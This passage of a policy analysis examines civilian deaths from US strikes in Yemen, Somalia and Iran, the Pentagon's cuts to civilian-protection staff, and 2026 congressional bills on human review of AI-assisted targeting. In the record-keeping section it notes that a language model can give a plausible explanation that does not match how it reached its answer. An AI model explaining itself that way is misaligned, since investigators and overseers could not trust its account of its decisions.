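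Much of the increase came from two attacks. On 17 April American aircraft bombed the fuel port of Ras Isa, killing 84 civilians by the Yemen Data Project's count and 80 by the Pentagon's. On 28 April they hit the complex near Saada that held African migrants. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* lists 68 killed and 47 injured there in its table but reverses the two numbers in its text. The Pentagon's total of 153 matches the table.

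The Yemen Data Project counted 238 deaths, about 86 of them outside those two attacks. Those 86 are still four times as many as in the whole of Biden's campaign, so the two attacks don't account for all of the increase.

The two attacks also seem to have had different causes. Planners would have known without an adviser that people worked at the Ras Isa port, so they probably decided to hit a valuable economic target and accept the deaths. An adviser could have argued against that decision but could not have corrected it as a mistake. Saada, which the Saudi-led coalition had bombed before, looks more like the kind of error that the programme was supposed to prevent. If a full staff had stopped only the Saada strike, the toll would have been about 170, or eight times that of the earlier campaign.

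The choice of targets also changed more broadly. According to Yemen Monitor's *Shocking Report*, Airwars found that the 2025 strikes harmed more people per strike and that, unlike under Biden, the harm was concentrated in crowded cities. A bomb aimed accurately at a building in Sanaa endangers more people than the same bomb aimed at a launcher on a hillside.

The timing also makes it harder to blame the cuts. The centre had 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, and the Pentagon gradually reduced the teams in the commands over the same months. No public record shows how many of Central Command's advisers were still in their jobs in April, or whether anyone showed them the target lists. If most of them were still there, the campaign is better evidence of how little influence they had than of what happened when they left.

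The centre later contributed to a classified study of the campaign's lessons. Wes Bryant, the centre's former head of harm assessments, called its contribution "nominal". A current official told The Intercept that others had "boxed out" the centre's staff when they tried to examine the strikes.

### Somalia, 2025 and 2026

American strikes in Somalia also increased sharply, from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, according to New America, a Washington think tank whose figures ProPublica cites. Total deaths rose from 189 to as many as 359, so deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. That fall may reflect attacks on smaller groups, and because the totals combine fighters and civilians, they cannot show whether strikes became safer for civilians.

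The pace of strikes stayed high in 2026. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counted at least 74 strikes partway through the year, most of them against al-Shabab, and the total later passed 100. In 2025 the main target had been the local branch of Islamic State. Because the change of target also changed where American forces bombed, the two years would be hard to compare even if the counts of civilian casualties were reliable.

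The worst reported incident took place near the Somali town of Jamaame on 15 or 16 November 2025. Airwars lists at least 21 people killed, including a pregnant woman and her four children. Some witnesses blamed American aircraft, while others blamed American-trained Somali commandos or clan militias. Africa Command announced several strikes in the area that week but none for 16 November. Any estimate of deaths caused by American forces that year would change considerably depending on whether it included these 21.

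By February 2026 the Pentagon had not confirmed any civilian deaths from its 2025 strikes in Somalia, and three reports were still open. But after reviewing footage of the April 2018 strike that killed Luul Mohamed and her daughter, Africa Command accepted in 2025 that a teenage boy had also died. So the command could still assess old cases after the cuts, although it took seven years to confirm a third death in a strike it had already investigated.

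### Iran, 2026

Estimates for Iran are much less certain, partly because the United States and Israel were bombing at the same time. As of March 2026, the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group with a network in Iran, had counted more than 1,200 civilians killed by the two countries, including nearly 200 children, and was still reviewing hundreds of other deaths. Just Security's article, published after the inspectors' report in May, gives at least 1,700 civilian casualties, a term that usually includes the wounded. By July the World Health Organization had put the death toll at 3,375, according to The Intercept, but that figure may include soldiers.

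Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how many of these deaths American and Israeli strikes each caused. The two countries had hit about 8,900 targets by 11 March. The early count of 1,200 civilian deaths works out to roughly 0.13 per target, compared with 0.70 per strike in Yemen. Even if the true death toll was twice as high, the rate would be well below Yemen's.

The rate was therefore apparently lower in the war that American forces fought with fewer civilian-protection staff. This does not show that the cuts were harmless, because a "target" and a "strike" are different units and many of the targets in Iran were military sites far from homes. The choice of targets strongly affects the figures. In June 2025, also after most of the cuts had begun, American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and the Pentagon assessed that no civilians had died.

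### The boat strikes

CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's count of 153 civilian deaths for 2025 leaves out the people it killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By July 2026, those strikes had killed more than 220 people. The Pentagon calls its targets "narco-terrorists" and reports no civilian casualties from the campaign, but critics regard the dead as civilians and the strikes as unlawful killings.

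That dispute is about whom the United States may attack at all. The attacking crews meant to kill the people on the boats, so these deaths should be counted separately from deaths caused by mistaken identity or by blasts that reached bystanders.

### How the cuts weaken the casualty record

The Pentagon counts a civilian casualty as confirmed if it "more likely than not" occurred. A team first checks whether a reported casualty matches an American operation. If it does, people who had no part in the strike study footage, intelligence and outside evidence, and may interview witnesses. Each stage takes staff time, so with fewer staff, the Pentagon will probably confirm fewer deaths.

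The bias can be large enough to reverse a trend. In an invented example, strikes kill 100 civilians in one year and 200 in the next. Investigators confirm 60 per cent of the deaths in the first year but, after cuts, only 20 per cent in the second:

- First year: 60% of 100 = 60 confirmed deaths
- Second year: 20% of 200 = 40 confirmed deaths

The official toll falls by a third while the real one doubles.

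The Pentagon confirmed more civilian deaths from its strikes in Yemen in 2025, the year of the cuts, than in 2024, but almost all of them occurred in two attacks that were too large and too widely reported to overlook. It has not publicly acknowledged any civilian deaths from the 2024 strikes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It confirmed 153 from 2025, almost two-thirds of the Yemen Data Project's count of 238, and 148 of those 153 people died at Ras Isa and Saada. Outside those two attacks, it had confirmed five of about 86 deaths, or 6 per cent. Fifteen other incidents were still awaiting a decision in February 2026, nine months after the campaign ended. Pentagon investigators had not interviewed witnesses or visited the site in any of the three confirmed cases, because the Houthis controlled the area.

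The record for Iran is thinner. In May 2026 Cooper told senators that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals, and knew of one active investigation arising from the use of 13,629 munitions. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend on the reports and had matched only the Minab school to an American strike. In a weekend, the team could have checked strike logs, the first stage of the Pentagon's procedure, but could hardly have completed full assessments.

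After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties there to Southern Command, but found that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon referred the matter to the centre, whose staff had by then shrunk to nine. Officials told The Intercept that those nine were not allowed to investigate major incidents.

Outside organisations can fill part of the gap, and their counts do not depend on the Pentagon's staffing. But these organisations cannot see strike logs or drone footage, which makes it hard to tell an American bomb from an Israeli or Somali one. Africa Command made this harder in 2025 when it stopped publishing casualty estimates. New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* questions whether even the command's strike counts are reliable.

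### Do the deaths show an effect?

The figures are strong evidence that American strikes in Yemen became deadlier for civilians in 2025, but weak evidence that staff cuts were the reason, because too many other things changed within a few months. The administration also loosened its approval rules, widened its categories of target and bombed far more often. *Trump Launched Nearly as Many Airstrikes in Five Months as Biden Did* cites ACLED, a conflict-monitoring group, which counted 529 American air strikes in Trump's first five months and 555 in Biden's four years, or about nine times as many a month under Trump.

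Each of these changes could raise the toll even without the cuts. They could also have made the cuts more harmful, because a force that attacks new kinds of targets at a higher rate has a greater need for someone to check them. The same leaders made all of these decisions, so it is difficult to find a campaign with one change and not the others.

The best evidence that the cuts led to more misidentified targets is still the commanders' 2025 warning that they would. Saada and Minab both look like the errors the commanders predicted, which gives the warning some support. But American forces also bombed wrong targets in Kunduz and Kabul before the programme existed, and no one has shown that an adviser who lost a job would otherwise have seen the target file in either recent case. There is stronger evidence that the cuts harmed the recording of casualties, because the Pentagon cancelled the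 database and commands could not handle the reports they received.

### A comparison that would settle it

The Pentagon could start by releasing monthly figures for the number of advisers in each command and the number of targets they examined. If the share of strikes that hit the wrong target rose soon after advisers left a command, and not in the months when approval rules changed, the cuts would be a likely cause. One outside organisation would have to count the errors throughout, so that a drop in official investigations could not hide them. Comparing commands with one another would be less informative, because most of them have not carried out strikes recently, according to the inspectors.

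A more direct test could use the target files from the Iran war. Two teams would separately judge the same 1,000 files, using only information available the day before the war began. One would consist of ordinary targeting staff, and the other would also include former civilian-protection advisers. Investigators would include 50 files on places that later proved to be civilian, but leave out the Minab school because everyone would recognise it.

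If the ordinary team rejected 15 of the 50 and the team with advisers rejected 30, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. That would be good evidence that the advisers notice mistakes that others miss. If both teams rejected about the same number, the cuts probably made little difference to which targets were wrong.

The test could not show whether commanders would have listened to advisers. Answering that would require the Pentagon to publish the warnings advisers gave before 2025 and what the commander did after each one.

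## Rules proposed to make human review effective

Several American bills from 2026 would require the Pentagon to record how an AI system selected a target and what the operator then did. Most attempts to judge oversight lack this kind of evidence. Other proposals would require training reviewers to override software or would hold a named commander responsible for each attack. The rules were often written with autonomous weapons in mind, so some fit decision-support systems better than others.

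### The rules in force

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

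The directive applies to weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones, so it can cover a missile launcher whose software points out targets to the crew. Maven supports many weapons but doesn't fire them, so most of its work falls outside the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that members of the House Armed Services Committee are concerned about AI generating target lists and want to extend the limits to mission planning and target selection.

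Some other rules already apply to such software. The law of war covers any tool an attacker uses, and two American laws require a civilian-harm policy and a centre to support it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to LawAI. But assessing a model on its own will not show whether a tired officer would notice its mistakes.

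The directive may soon change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite it. Liang attributes the Senate's sudden interest partly to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) in the U.S. Senate on 4 June. The bill would require the Pentagon to design and use its autonomous weapons and AI so that people keep "ultimate human responsibility" for force. A commander or operator would have to be able to understand the context in which a system works, supervise or stop it, and ensure that its use is lawful.

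Other senators introduced related bills in May and June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares their provisions, and this table lists those most relevant to reviewing targets.

| Sponsors | Main requirement for review |
|---|---|
| Kelly (S. 4682) | Keep records of target data, the system's logic and operators' actions |
| Gillibrand | Send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for extra review |
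| Schiff | Name a commander who answers for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Coons and Reed | Sort AI systems by how much human judgment they need |
| Slotkin | Ban autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment, with a waiver |
| Kelly and Cotton | Study how AI affects the skills of military personnel |

Any of these proposals would most likely become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The committee took most of its AI rules from Coons and Reed and a substantial part from Kelly. Section 1647 covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and the committee dropped Slotkin's waiver.

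The House version is shorter and gives the Pentagon more discretion, but it clearly covers Maven. Its section 1524 would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

The House passed its version, but the Senate's stalled when a vote to open debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A newer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The AI provisions described here come from the summer versions, and negotiators can change or drop them.

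### Old data

The bills do little about the outdated records that put the Minab school on a target list. They mostly regulate the decision to use force, but Just Security points out that AI can introduce errors much earlier, while analysts are building a target's file. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI.

Gillibrand's extra review comes closest to a remedy, but only if the Pentagon treats a file based on seven-year-old images as "uncertain". Schiff's bill would also help, by requiring tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. For example, testers could put a new clinic across the road from an ammunition warehouse and see whether the system and the officers using it found the clinic.

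At Minab, though, commanders reportedly bypassed a warning that the intelligence was old, and they might have bypassed another one too. A stronger rule would block approval of any file with evidence older than a set limit until someone rechecked the evidence or a named commander accepted the risk in writing.

Such a block would cause delay, so the rule would need an exception for imminent threats. Strikes on long-standing buildings can usually wait, and the files on those buildings are also the most likely to be out of date.

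### Too little time

None of the Senate bills limits how fast a force may select targets. Small Wars Journal (2026) expects human review to conflict with the military's plans and says one of them "will need to budge". It cites a report in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope".

Human Rights Watch wants these systems limited to a speed and scale that their users can mentally handle. One way to do this would be to set a minimum review time per target, which would limit how many targets a given number of reviewers could handle. With a 30-minute minimum, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day could review at most 480 targets a day. That would have allowed the American average of about 340 a day in Iran, but not the 1,000 of the first day, which would have required about 42 reviewers.

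Just Security acknowledges that the American military tends to resist limits on pace. Commanders could fairly argue that some targets need five minutes and others five hours, but setting the minimum review time as an average across each shift would allow for this variation. A reviewer could also meet the minimum by leaving a file open for half an hour without reading it, which a log of the documents opened would make easier to detect. The cap would still be useful for planning, because a commander who wanted more targets would first have to find more reviewers.

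### Deference to the software

The Senate committee would require training in how to question, override or disengage AI. S. 4682 would add regular tests of whether operators can identify targets by hand, so that operators can still work when the software fails. The tests might also make operators less likely to defer to the software, since people who can judge a target themselves have less need to accept its answer.

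Training is the easiest of these requirements to meet without changing how operators review targets. A command can report that every operator has finished a course, even if the operators approve the same bad targets as before. In the experiment with cell samples, warning people about AI errors had little effect while they were using the software.

Performance standards would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. S. 4682 gives the Pentagon's director of operational testing 18 months to publish standards that include benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". One benchmark could be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. But the standards would cover AI in autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could leave out Maven. The testing office may also lack the staff, because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

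Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver only if the defense secretary showed that an autonomous weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. This numerical test is clearer than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment. For decision-support software, however, the useful comparison is between people working with the software and people working without it.

Critics most often object to the word "appropriate." One told Responsible Statecraft that leaving it undefined created a loophole that would probably make Slotkin's bill meaningless. Klare, who wrote about AI's role in the Iran war, replied that the bill's exceptions were strict and that senior officials would have to justify using them, but he conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

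### Authority to refuse

Many proposals would require a person to make the final decision. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI urges Congress to give service members final authority over lethal autonomous weapons. The same rule would change little for Maven, where a commander already has final authority but an analyst who doubts a target often does not.

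The Senate committee's training would teach staff to override software, which is different from delaying a strike that a commander wants. S. 4682 would let operators report concerns "without fear of reprisal", but only about a system's reliability or the adequacy of its controls and displays. An analyst who thought a particular building was a school would gain no power to block its approval as a target.

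Schiff's bill would make a named commander accountable under military and international law. A commander who must answer personally for a strike has a reason to listen to doubts about it. But the bill allows one commander to answer for a "class of engagements", so one signature could cover hundreds of targets.

Congress could instead let any reviewer place a hold on a target. Only a named commander could lift it, and would have to give a written reason. The hold would bring the reviewer's doubt to someone with authority and keep it on file. Officers may object that this gives junior staff a veto and divides command, but the commander could lift the hold in a minute. If reviewers placed holds on everything to protect themselves, commanders would soon lift them without reading the reasons, so the military would need to track how often holds turned out to be justified.

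### A record for later

S. 4682 has the most detailed provision on records. It would require AI systems to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for investigators to review an attack afterwards. For the ammunition warehouse, an investigator should be able to see which images the software used, why it ranked the warehouse highly, and whether the officer opened the photograph that showed the clinic.

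Two phrases weaken the record-keeping requirement. It applies "to the maximum extent practicable", which lets the Pentagon decide that full records are impractical. The records also have to support "post-engagement review", so the Pentagon might keep them only for targets it attacked. Without records of rejected recommendations, nobody could calculate how often reviewers reject them.

"Decision logic" is also hard to record for some models. A rule-based program can list the conditions a target met, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Investigators would learn more from the model's inputs, exact output and software version, which would let them rerun the case.

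The military's most serious objection is that a detailed record could reveal intelligence sources or help an enemy hide. But the records could stay classified while the Pentagon published totals, such as the number of recommendations, rejections and errors confirmed later. Delay is a weaker objection to record-keeping than to other proposed rules, because software can log most of this information automatically.

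The bill would also set up a central repository for incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. These near misses would show which errors reviewers catch. But a rise in reports could mean that the software had become worse, that reviewers had become better at catching errors, or that staff had become more willing to report.

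S. 4682 would also create a civilian-harm office under the defense secretary to oversee how forces include civilian protection in targeting. Just Security notes that this part of the bill is not specific to AI and has no link to the rest. The Pentagon's dispute with its inspector general over the existing laws suggests that an office can remain in place officially without enough staff to do its work.

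### The UN exchanges and Britain's plans

Governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI, which the UN General Assembly had called for in resolution 80/58. In a briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked for a moratorium on AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states could ensure reliable data, meaningful human control and systems whose results people can explain and trace. Human Rights Watch also asked states to agree on good practice for testing, legal reviews, audits and reviews after attacks.

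A moratorium would address every failure caused by the software, but not one caused by a human analyst's outdated file. It would be very hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot see whether software put a target on a list. Because of the word "basis", Israel could also claim to comply without changing anything, since it already says that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack. Supporters can reply that the traceability they want would let inspectors check such claims, but armed forces would first have to accept inspection.

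Earlier international statements are less demanding. Human Rights Watch criticises the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and similar texts for abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure states' existing duties. Shared testing methods look more achievable than a moratorium, since allies that use the same software have a practical reason to want them.

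Britain is meanwhile trying to make targeting faster. In 2025 its forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. They presented it as a way to strike a target within minutes of finding it, rather than hours or days, and so to double the army's lethality.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry will not be able to tell whether reviewers who have minutes make more mistakes than reviewers who had hours.

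### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use". A dispute followed between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel label, imposed under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic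 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Even if Anthropic wins, its two bans would not make anyone check targets more carefully. Shoker and Dorsey argue that such red lines are a low standard because they cover extreme cases and omit the decision-support tools that companies already supply. Claude could help prepare a target list in Maven without violating either ban, as long as a person approved the strikes.

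The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that refuses. Just Security reports that in a June 2026 court filing, the Pentagon's AI chief said under oath that a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven's work during strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

The government opposes supplier limits on the grounds that a company should not be able to interfere with a military operation. That objection is much weaker against a duty to disclose, because contracts could require suppliers to share test results and known weaknesses and to report every update, without giving them any say over a strike. Shoker and Dorsey want companies to provide enough information for states to show, before deployment, that their use of these tools is lawful. They also want independent auditors to examine how people work with the software.

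### Which rules would produce evidence

The proposals differ in how much anyone could learn from them about whether review works.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Data it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck files past a set age | Old data | How often old files proved wrong, and how often commanders waived the check |
| Minimum review time | Too little time | Minutes spent and documents opened for each target |
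| Performance standards for reviewers | Deference | Share of bad targets caught, with and without the software |
| Holds on doubtful targets | No authority to refuse | Number of holds, and what commanders did with them |
| Records of data, logic and actions | No later record | Rejection rates, if rejected targets are included |
| Incident repository | No later record | Types of error caught, but not the share missed |
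| Disclosure by suppliers | Deference | Known weaknesses and the dates of software updates |

Records under S. 4682 would be the most useful starting point because researchers could use them to study review time, deference and refusals together. But the records would describe only the review. To find out whether better review saves lives, the Pentagon would have to give each recommendation an identification number and include that number in the record of the strike and in any later report of civilian deaths. Analysts could then compare the harm from targets that got a second check with the harm from similar targets that did not.

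S. 4682 does not require that link. Under the bill, Congress's defence committees would receive findings from the incident repository in classified briefings at least twice a year, so the public would see them only if the Pentagon or Congress released them.
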